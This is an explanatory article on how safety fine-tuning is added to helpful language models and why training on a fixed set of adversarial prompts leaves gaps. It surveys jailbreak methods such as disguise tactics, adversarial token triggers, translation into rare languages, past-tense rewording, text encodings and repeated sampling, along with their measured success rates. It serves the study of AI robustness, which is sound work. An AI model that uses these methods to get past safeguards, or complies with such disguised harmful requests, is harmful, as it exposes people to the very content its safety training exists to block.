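# Safety fine-tuning on top of a helpful language model, and the limits of training on a fixed set of adversarial prompts

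## From text predictor to helpful assistant

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of training that teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests or answer them safely. Developers usually do it late, after they have trained the model on a vast amount of text and taught it to follow instructions. They typically use a collection of harmful and manipulative prompts, along with examples or judgments of how the model should respond. But people can phrase a harmful request in far more ways than any collection can hold, and users have been finding wordings that get around the training since ChatGPT came out.

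Why those wordings work has a lot to do with what the model could already do before anyone taught it to refuse.

### Predicting the next token

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network on an enormous body of text, compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjust the weights to make those tokens slightly more probable. Web pages usually make up much of this text, alongside textbooks, academic papers, code and synthetic data, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test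 such models for reasoning.

This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example from OpenAI. Asked for a short story in French about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, produced three more story assignments. This is useless as an answer, but it is a sensible guess at how a web page might continue, since a page with one writing exercise often has several.

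The pretraining objective does not distinguish harmful text from harmless text. Training favours the likely continuation of a document, whether it opens like a recipe or like a guide to committing fraud. Base models therefore reproduce the patterns in their data "indiscriminately", including toxicity and misinformation, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, adds that a pretrained model can leak private information and explain how to do illegal things. The same pretraining also gives the model the knowledge that makes it useful.

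### Teaching a model to be useful

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in two broad steps. In the first, instruction tuning, they collect prompts, have people write good answers to them, and train the model to predict those answers. The training works much as it did for the base model, but on different text. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 training prompts for this step, some written by the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers.

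In the second step, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The researchers used these pairs to train a separate network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, and training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the other. Once trained, it can score answers that no person has looked at.

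The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used in this step had no human labels, since the reward model scored the answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes a newer alternative, direct preference optimisation, which drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

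A reward model only roughly approximates human judgment. When the OpenAI team tested reward models on contractors whose rankings they had left out of training, the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which the contractors agreed with one another. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum accuracy at 60 to 75%. They also warn that developers tend to assume the language model is improving as long as its reward is rising, even though the reward model has only learned preferences from a fixed dataset that may be very different from what users will ask. This warning applies equally to preferences for refusing.

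Still, the method worked well. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The main training run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. The same outline is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, and mentions crowd workers who choose between answers.

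### What the helpful model can do, and will do

Most of what such a model knows comes from pretraining, and post-training mainly changes how the model uses that knowledge. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training had little influence on where they store factual knowledge.

Fine-tuning also changes the model's behavior on requests unlike its training examples. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, yet the model wrote a French story about a frog and answered questions about computer code. GPT-3 could do such things only with more careful prompting. The evidence is thin, because Ouyang and colleagues show only a few prompts they picked themselves and did not measure the effect. They also note that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Still, the model seems to have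 learned a general habit of following instructions, which extended to languages and formats in which the contractors had taught it very little.

The habit of following instructions has no built-in exception for harmful ones. When training InstructGPT, the OpenAI team put helpfulness first, even where a user asked for something potentially harmful, and left the harder design choices for later work. They say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they mostly do as the user asks, "even if that could lead to harm in the real world". When told to be toxic, InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. In this narrow sense helpfulness makes a model more dangerous, because a helpful model carries out harmful requests that a base model might answer with more requests.

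Developers sometimes keep a version like this for testing. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of its 2026 model, with reduced harmlessness training, to test how well the model could run a simulated social-media campaign to depress voter turnout. At the hardest setting, the variant earned a median of 29.5 points out of 32. The fully trained model refused to take part. Presumably the two had much the same knowledge and skill and differed in the safety layer, the further training that teaches a helpful model to refuse or to answer safely.

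### Two things people mean by "base model"

Strictly, a "base model" is one that has only been pretrained, and *Position* uses the term this way. But people also use it for whatever model a stage of training starts from. Lambert and Calandra, for instance, describe RLHF as a set of steps "on top of a base language model", although the reinforcement learning in InstructGPT started from a model that had already learned from demonstrations. Someone who talks about adding safety training to a base model may well mean a model that already follows instructions.

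Even the strict sense of "base model" is less clear-cut than it used to be. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot rule out the presence of other language models' output in the training text of recent base models such as Llama or Mistral. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, contains transcripts of conversations with assistants. Some developers also add a "mid-training" stage on a smaller, more specialised selection of text before post-training.

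This may be why the literature disagrees about whether base models refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states flatly that they do not. A year later, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reported a test with 100 harmful prompts in which the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, opened 21% of its replies with a stock refusal such as "I can't". The figure was 99% after supervised fine-tuning and 98% for the assistant that Meta released. This measure is crude, because a reply that starts with an apology can still go on to help. Still, a base model that has seen many chatbot transcripts could easily have learned to open some replies this way.

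A base model has learned only to predict text, while a helpful model has learned to follow instructions usefully but has not yet had safety training. Real training runs blur this distinction somewhat. For example, the InstructGPT contractors already took biased or toxic language into account when they judged answers. Safety training is applied to the helpful model, so it has to deal with that model's breadth and readiness to comply.

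### Attacks and how to count them

An adversarial prompt is an input that someone writes to get an answer the model's developers trained it to avoid. If it works, it is a jailbreak. Usage varies, though. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) applies "jailbreak attack" to any attempt to get an on-topic reply to a forbidden request by altering the request, even if the attempt fails. An attack family is a group of adversarial prompts that work in the same way, for example by disguising the request or by spreading it over several turns of conversation. A family can contain any number of prompts, so blocking a few may or may not do much to block the rest. In prompt injection, which is closely related, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read on someone else's behalf, such as an email.

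Any list of prompts, whether for training or testing, is a sample from a larger population. The prompt distribution is that population together with how often each kind of prompt occurs in it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that testers must specify this distribution, because a score on a list is informative only to the extent that the list represents the prompts people worry about. Lists often represent those prompts poorly. In one published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, they found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts filed under political activities.

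The standard measure of how well an attack works is the attack success rate, which can differ greatly depending on whether testers count attempts or requests. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and every request gets a harmful answer exactly once. The success rate is 10% per attempt, because 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, but 100% per request. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published rates generally use requests as the unit, even though the name suggests a share of attacks.

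When success is counted by request, the number of tries matters a great deal. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, the chance is about 60% over 90 tries, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, and 98% over 392. The figure of 392 tries comes from an earlier study that Chouldechova and colleagues critique. That study drew 392 responses per request for its own attack but only one for a rival attack, and concluded that its own was more effective.

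Anthropic publishes both figures for its prompt injection tests, where an automated attacker got 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the company's extra detectors switched off, and the models reasoning before they answered, the results were:

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

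Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust per attempt, but about equally robust per scenario. Which measure matters depends on how many tries a real attacker would get, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Repeating a prompt can get past a model's refusals without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts from another study to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had a success rate of 88% against the same model. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different judges and some of the prompts were hardly harmful. Still, it suggests that one refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing the same prompt.

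An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. The attacks succeeded on 96% of requests when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but on 2.7% when a second language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one target model and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. Nobody had checked the second model's verdicts against human labels, so the researchers do not treat them as the truth either, but 96% is plainly far too high.

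All of these measures test how a model behaves on prompts unlike the examples its developer thought to include. Early results for instruction following were encouraging because a model trained almost entirely on English prompts also followed French ones. Developers teach refusal in a similar way, using a limited list of harmful prompts, which raises the question of how far the refusal extends to prompts outside the list.

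## How safety training is added to a helpful model

Developers use example answers, comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning to train the model for safety, just as they did to make it helpful. The main difference is the data.

According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), frontier developers keep their safety training data private even when they publish a model's weights. Tülu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) released the prompts, answers and code they used to turn Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. The models are old now, but the recipe is complete, and researchers still use it to study safety training.

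### Collecting the prompts

Harmful prompts come from red teams (people who attack a model to find its failures), from the chat logs of ordinary users, and from other language models. Tülu 3 draws on all of these through three public datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts in the first training stage | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | Harmful requests, plain and disguised, with harmless lookalikes |
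| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | A similar mixture, plus prompts from users and paid annotators |
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | Requests to turn down for other reasons, such as a question with missing information |

Together they make up about 12% of the 939,344 prompts in that stage.

*WildTeaming at Scale* built the WildJailbreak dataset starting from two public logs of chatbot conversations. From the conversations that a moderation tool had flagged, it kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer out of a lightly safety-trained model. A manual reading of about 200 of these prompts produced 35 tactics for disguising a request. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and for new ones, which brought the total to about 5,700 after duplicates were merged. Language models then applied random selections of the tactics to plain harmful requests. The full dataset has 262,000 prompts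 with answers.

Half of the dataset's categories contain harmless prompts. Some of these prompts only sound harmful, and others disguise a harmless request with the same techniques that attackers use. Without such examples, a model could learn to refuse any prompt with an alarming word or an elaborate fictional frame. Lambert and colleagues likewise found that contrasting prompts such as those in CoCoNot helped prevent over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

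The flagged prompts from users combined 6.3 tactics on average, compared with about two in samples from three older safety datasets. Part of this difference arises because the researchers kept only prompts that had worked on a model, but it still shows how mild much of the earlier training material was.

WildGuardMix began as training data for a moderation tool, a model that labels prompts and answers as harmful or harmless. According to the counts in *WildGuard* (2024), language models wrote about 87% of the dataset's 86,759 training items, paid annotators about 11% and real users about 2%. Many of the model-written prompts borrow tactics from users, so users influenced the data more than their 2% share suggests. Still, Tülu 3 learned about attackers mostly from model-written imitations of their prompts.

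### Writing and labelling the answers

Each prompt in the first training stage needs an answer for the model to imitate. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them. The answers in WildGuardMix came from weaker models, so they had GPT-4o write new ones. Tülu 3 therefore learned partly to refuse what GPT-4o refuses. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* paper (2026) that developers now train models either to refuse a harmful request or to complete it safely.

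Safety training also requires deciding which requests are harmful. *WildGuard* used GPT-4 for most of this labeling and checked 500 of its labels against the majority vote of human annotators. The labels matched the majority vote on 92% of items for whether the prompt was harmful, 82% for whether the response was harmful, and 95% for whether the response was a refusal.

The annotators often disagreed with one another. On a separate test set, their agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal, but only 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a response was harmful. People find it harder to judge whether a model should have refused than whether it did, and their uncertainty carries over to a model trained on their labels.

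### Training on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning on these answers works the same way as in instruction tuning. Lambert and colleagues mixed the safety examples with mathematics, code and general chat, and trained on the combined set twice.

To measure what the safety examples added, they also trained the 8-billion-weight version without them. Its safety score, an average over six tests of how often it correctly refused or complied, dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, while most of its other abilities stayed about the same. A score of 74.7 is still surprisingly high for a model with no dedicated safety data. The model may have learned to refuse from the rest of the training mixture, much of which came from assistants that refuse some requests themselves.

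The 93.1 also needs some caution, because it mostly measures how Tülu 3 handles the kinds of attacks it trained on. Two of the six tests come from the same projects as the training data, and the moderation tool trained on WildGuardMix determined whether Tülu 3 had refused. Lambert and colleagues did remove training prompts that overlapped with the tests, but they looked for shared runs of eight tokens, which would miss paraphrases. For every skill except safety, they also had a test they had not consulted while developing the model.

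### Optimising for preferred answers

Demonstrations show the model good answers only. Preference training also uses the answers that a judge, either a person or another model, rejected. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often a judge prefers one answer to the other:

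P(judge prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

The judge picks each answer half the time when the gap is 0, and picks the better answer about 99.8% of the time when the gap is 6.

Reinforcement learning then looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving far from where it started. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π(y|x) for the same probability in the model under training. The objective, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states it, is to choose π to maximise

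E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is an average over prompts *x* drawn from a set D and answers *y* drawn from π. The second term is the KL penalty. For one prompt, the KL divergence is the sum over all possible answers of π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and this is also averaged over the prompts in D. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. Developers want some penalty because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and because without the penalty π may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

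The best possible π has a simple form. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting a model's answers to individual users, gives a short derivation. Fix one prompt, and add a term λ · (Σ π(y|x) − 1) to the objective to make the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) must be zero:

r(x, y) − β · (log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y|x) gives π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), times a factor that is the same for every answer. Since the probabilities sum to 1, that factor must be 1/Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers. Hence

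π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is strictly concave, so it has only one maximum. The best model multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose a helpful model answers a harmful request 90% of the time and refuses the other 10%. The reward model scores the refusal 6 points higher, and β is 1. The odds of a harmful answer start at 9 to 1. Training multiplies them by exp(−6), or about 0.0025, so they fall to about 0.022 to 1. The model now gives the harmful answer about 2.2% of the time.

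This is a large improvement, but at 2.2%, someone who sends the same prompt 50 times still has about a 67% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A smaller β would reduce the probability of a harmful answer further, to about one in 18,000 at β = 0.5, while β = 2 would leave it at 31%. No positive β and finite reward gap can bring it to zero, because the formula multiplies a probability that is already above zero by a positive factor.

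The optimum also depends on how likely the starting model is to give the harmful answer. Suppose another wording makes the helpful model comply 99.9% of the time. With the same reward gap of 6 and β at 1, the harmful answer still has a probability of 71% at the optimum, even though the reward model is equally accurate on both prompts.

Real training only approximates this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that practical algorithms optimise substitutes for the objective. A trained model may refuse more or less often than the formula predicts, so the 2.2% illustrates how the penalty works but doesn't predict how any actual model will behave.

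The formula also leads to direct preference optimisation, the method that does without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. A developer can therefore put the model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on pairs directly. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Tülu 3 uses a version that also corrects for the length of the answers.

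### The prompts that nobody grades

The objective averages only over prompts in D, so its value is the same whether the model refuses a prompt outside D or complies with it. The derivation treated each prompt separately, so if a model stored its answers in a table with one row per prompt, training would change only the rows for prompts in D and leave the helpful model's original answers in the rest.

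A neural network has no such table and processes all prompts with the same weights, so an update that makes the model refuse one request also affects its responses to others. Safety training depends on this generalisation, because hardly any harmful request from a real user will match a training prompt word for word. But neither the objective nor the derivation shows how far the refusals will generalise.

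In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much the spread depends on the base model. They used 75 base models with a billion weights each, three trained on each of 25 collections of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each base model on the Tülu 3 safety data in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They then sent each of these models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times per prompt, after removing prompts that overlapped with the training data.

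Two models from the same pretraining run broke on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same text, and only slightly further, to 0.779, for models pretrained on different text. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same text.

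A correlation of 0.811 is still high, so the models shared many weaknesses. But they also had different weaknesses, even though their safety prompts were identical and their pretraining differed only in the random starting point and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues saw almost the same effect when they used other public safety data. A developer therefore could not have predicted from the safety data alone which jailbreaks would work on these models. The models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones might be more consistent.

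### Safety and helpfulness in one mixture

Many developers mix safety data with helpfulness data, so the description so far, in which they add safety training to a finished helpful model, is simplified. Tülu 3's first training stage taught both at once, so there was never a finished helpful version without safety training. *WildTeaming at Scale* blended WildJailbreak into a general instruction dataset and found that more safety data made the models safer without reducing their general abilities.

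Mixing changes the behaviour that the KL penalty preserves. If the first stage has reduced the probability of a harmful answer to 2%, preference training starts from that probability, and a reward gap of 6 in favour of refusing would reduce it to about one in 20,000. But if the judge scored the harmful answer 2 points higher than the refusal, its probability would rise from 2% to 13%.

Something like this may have happened to Tülu 3. For the preference stage, GPT-4o rated answers on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, with no rating for safety. The last stage used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and contained no safety prompts. The 8-billion-weight model's scores, in percent, changed as follows:

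| After this stage | Average of six safety tests | Known jailbreak templates | Lookalike test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 93.1 | 88.3 | 90.4 |
| Preferences | 87.2 | 69.7 | 92.4 |
| Checkable tasks | 85.5 | 62.0 | 93.3 |

The middle column comes from 300 prompts that put harmful requests into well-known jailbreak templates. The lookalike test has 450 prompts, 250 of which are harmless requests that sound harmful, and the model has to tell these from the harmful ones. The model got slightly better at this distinction but lost much of its resistance to the templates. The model with 70 billion weights shows the same pattern. Lambert and colleagues did not test whether a safety rating in the preference stage would have prevented the decline, so the missing rating is only a plausible cause.

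### Demonstrations or preferences

In theory, preference training should make refusals harder to break than training on demonstrations does, because preference pairs lower the probability of the harmful answer as well as raising the probability of a refusal. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) compared how models trained each way behave under attack.

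The main attack Meade and colleagues used was an adversarial trigger, a string of 20 tokens that usually looks like nonsense. A program, which needs access to the model's weights, appends the trigger to 25 harmful instructions and changes its tokens step by step to make a compliant answer more likely. They measured how many percentage points the trigger added to the attack success rate, the share of the 25 instructions that got a harmful answer. Llama-Guard, a separate safety model, judged the answers.

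The table shows the rise after 100 steps of the search, averaged over three triggers per model, next to how often the models gave harmful answers without an attack. The no-attack figures come from the 2024 preprint of the same paper and are averaged over five sets of harmful instructions.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers without a trigger | Rise after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Preferences | 0.0% | 0 points |
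| Starling-7B-β | Preferences | 1.0% | 0 points |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Demonstrations | 0.2% | 40 points or more |
| Saferpaca-7B | Demonstrations | 2.1% | 40 points or more |
| SelfAlign-7B | Demonstrations | 4.8% | 40 points or more |
| Vicuna-7B | Demonstrations | 12.0% | 40 points or more |

The most telling case is DistilLlama2-7B, which Meade and colleagues made by training a Llama 2 base model on the answers of Llama2-7B-Chat. It refused plain harmful requests about as reliably as Llama2-7B-Chat, but the triggers quickly got it to comply, while the original model resisted them.

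Triggers also transferred more easily to models trained on demonstrations. Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer to the two preference-trained models in the table. Across the six preference-trained models in the study, even triggers optimised directly on a model often failed. For Llama2-13B-Chat, the average rise was 4 points.

Preference training may not be what makes some models more robust, because the models differ in much else. Several of the preference-trained ones had also gone through extensive red teaming by people, whereas Saferpaca-7B learned from only a few hundred safety demonstrations. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, Meade and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on the same Anthropic dataset twice, once with demonstrations and once with direct preference optimisation. The two versions broke equally fast and about equally often.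 This was their only controlled comparison, and it showed no advantage for preference training. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for preference training to work well.

The failure to find a trigger is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each search stopped after at most 24 hours, and some searches on preference-trained models had made no progress by then. A longer search or a different kind of attack might have succeeded. Tülu 3's resistance to jailbreak templates fell during preference training, which is another reason for doubt. The behavior the judge rewards probably matters at least as much as the choice of method.

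### Fixed during training, refreshed between releases

Tülu 3 was trained on a fixed prompt set, meaning that Lambert and colleagues chose all the prompts before training on them and nothing the model did during training changed the list. Reinforcement learning does not by itself make the set change, because the model can keep writing new answers to the same prompts. If the model develops a weakness to a wording that is not on the list, its answers to that wording are never graded.

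A developer can still update the set of adversarial prompts for the next model. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues spent six months training successively stronger attack models, the last of which learned by self-play against defending models. They used these attack models to help train every production model since GPT-5.2. They did this because datasets of attacks from human red-teamers, prompted models and real incidents are limited, and a model can quickly overfit to the attack patterns in them while remaining vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

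A set of training prompts can therefore be fixed for one training run even if the company keeps adding to its collection. Each new release is also trained on attacks that people or attack models have found since the last one. But once a model is released, the prompts it was trained on don't change, and people can keep looking for ways around its training until the next release.

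## Why a finite set of adversarial prompts leaves gaps

Safety training on a fixed set of prompts also teaches a model to refuse many prompts outside the set, but the training objective does not control which ones. Researchers describe the remaining gap by comparing the model's performance on the worst attacks built from its training examples with its performance on the worst attacks it could encounter.

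### Risk on the training set and beyond it

Image recognition has a comparable problem, in which changes too small for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel a picture. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on the most damaging of these changes. The developer first chooses an attack model, a precise definition of what an attacker may change. For images, this is often a limit on how much each pixel's value can change. Training then alternates between searching for the allowed change that most increases the current network's error and adjusting the weights to reduce that error.

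For a language model, let *x* be a harmful prompt and V(x) the set of variants that the attack model allows, including *x* itself. The loss L(x′) is high if the model tends to answer the variant *x′* harmfully and low if it tends to refuse. The empirical robust risk takes the highest loss in V(x) for each of the *n* prompts in the training set D and averages the results:

R(D) = (1/n) · Σ max L(x′)

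The sum runs over the prompts *x* in D, and the maximum over the variants *x′* in V(x). The population robust risk is the same average over all relevant prompts, weighted by how often each occurs. If q is the distribution of those prompts,

R(q) = E[max L(x′)], with *x* drawn from q

If the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else, R(D) is the share of training prompts with at least one variant that gets a harmful answer, and R(q) is the same share among all relevant prompts. Developers want a low R(q), but they can only train to reduce R(D). Ordinary safety fine-tuning covers even less because it doesn't search for bad variants. In effect, V(x) contains only the prompt as written.

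Mądry and colleagues point out that a worst-case loss near zero guarantees that no allowed change can fool the network. But the guarantee covers only the changes in V(x), the allowed set. A limit on pixel changes is easy to write down, but no simple rule covers every way of rewording a request without changing what it asks for. Developers therefore use a narrower set of changes, such as adding a string of tokens or slightly shifting a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the network.

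### Two ways to miss a failure

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) attributes the remaining failures of language models to two kinds of error. In a search error, the training set contains the right prompt, but the developer fails to find its worst variant. In a coverage error, the training set lacks a whole kind of prompt. A longer search reduces search errors, but it cannot find prompts that aren't variants of anything in the set.

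One of their experiments shows the two errors separately by comparing versions of a small Llama 3 chat model on 100 harmful requests. One version was trained on a fixed set of prompts, with a search for the most damaging shift in the embeddings. Another was trained without the search, on a more varied set of prompts generated by a second language model. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack got a harmful answer.

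| Extra training | Random alterations of the prompt | Newly generated, natural-sounding prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Fixed set, with search | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Varied set, no search | 88% | 23% | 88% |

Each version resisted the attack its training resembled and mostly failed against the other. An attacker who could choose among all five attacks would have beaten both versions equally often. The 23% result somewhat overstates robustness, because the same technique generated the training and test prompts, though from different collections of requests. As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose Distributional Adversarial Training, which combines the varied prompts with the search.

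### A low average can hide the gap

Coverage errors are easy to overlook, because the missing prompts may be rare in normal use. Take an invented example. A model fails on 1% of harmful prompts in wordings that its safety training covers and on 40% in wordings that it does not. Uncovered wordings make up 1% of ordinary traffic. The average failure rate is then

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%

An attacker has no reason to follow the ordinary mix of wordings, and one who uses only wordings that training didn't cover succeeds 40% of the time. If each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%.

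A developer could easily miss this. In a random sample of 1,000 harmful prompts from ordinary traffic, about 10 would have uncovered wordings. The model would fail on about 4 of those and about 10 of the rest. If the developer tested on prompts held out from the training collection, no uncovered wordings would appear, and the failure rate would be 1%. More training on covered wordings might cut their failure rate to 0.1%. The average failure rate on ordinary traffic would then drop from 1.39% to about 0.5%, which looks like good progress, but the attacker would still succeed 40% of the time by using uncovered wordings.

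*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that a model can be highly accurate on ordinary data and still have adversarial failures, as long as the inputs that trigger them make up a tiny share of that data.

The 99.4% holds only if the tries are independent, which real tries usually are not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. A single try got a harmful answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o for 57% of the requests. If every try on every request had the same 57% chance, three tries would have reached 92%. In fact the rate was only 88% after 20 tries, and for many of the models they tested it levelled off after about ten. Some requests are harder to get answered than others. In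 the invented example, if the model always answered 40% of the requests and never answered the rest, ten tries would be no better than one. So the attacker's success rate within ten tries lies between 40% and 99.4%, which is far above 1.39% even at the low end.

### Why more examples may not be enough

Collecting more prompts may not be enough, because robustness can require far more data than ordinary accuracy does. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a deliberately simple problem.

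In this problem, each data point is a list of *d* numbers with a class label of +1 or −1. Points of class +1 scatter around a centre θ, whose entries have a typical size of 1, and points of class −1 scatter around −θ. The random scatter in each entry is typically about d^(1/4) times a small constant, so when *d* is large, a single entry is almost useless for predicting the class. But a classifier can combine all the entries by multiplying each by a weight, adding the results and predicting the class from the sign of the total.

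For ordinary accuracy, one labelled example is enough. The classifier can use the entries of that example as its weights, with their signs flipped if the example belongs to class −1. Its error rate is then at most 1%, with high probability.

Now let an attacker shift every entry by up to ε. The most damaging shift pushes each entry against the sign of its weight, which moves the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A rough calculation, leaving out constants, shows what this does:

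- The part of the total that points to the right class is about *d*, because each of the *d* entries contributes about 1.
- With weights from a single example, each weight is mostly scatter of size d^(1/4). The attacker can therefore move the total by about ε · d · d^(1/4).
- Averaging *n* examples shrinks the scatter in each weight by a factor of √n, so the attacker can move the total by only about ε · d · d^(1/4) / √n.
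- This is smaller than *d* once *n* is larger than about ε² · √d.

Schmidt and colleagues also show that no learning algorithm could do much better. With fewer than about ε² · √d / log d examples, the robust error is close to 50%, the same as random guessing. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with √d, which is 1,000 for a problem with a million dimensions, while ordinary accuracy still takes only one example. The proof uses just one fixed shift per class, so the attacker does not need to see the trained classifier.

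Something similar happened with real images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The researchers trained a network against attacks until it classified almost all the attacked training images correctly. On new images, it was right 87% of the time without an attack but only 47% under attack, so much of its resistance to attacks did not carry over.

These results don't show how many prompts a language model would need. The theorem covers small numerical shifts, not rewordings, and its result depends on the data. In a second simple problem, where every entry was either +1 or −1, rounding the inputs removed the need for extra data entirely. Still, Hu and colleagues give the need for extra data and the great variety of natural language as the two reasons why adversarial training of language models generalises poorly.

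The variety of adversarial prompts quickly outgrows a dataset. WildJailbreak was built from roughly 5,700 tactics for disguising harmful requests, which form more than 16 million pairs, over 60 times the number of prompts in the dataset. A network does not need an example of every pair if it learns what harmful requests have in common, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### Capabilities that reach further than refusals

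Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining. A model may learn from pretraining to process an unusual encoding, a rare language or an odd document format, and instruction tuning may carry over to all of them. If safety training doesn't carry over as well, the model can follow harmful requests in these forms but won't refuse them. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation.

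The clearest example from Wei and colleagues used a standard way of encoding text as other characters. When both the request and the answer were encoded, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them to only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input. Greater capability had made the other models more vulnerable to this attack, although some role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves, because safety training must cover every new capability.

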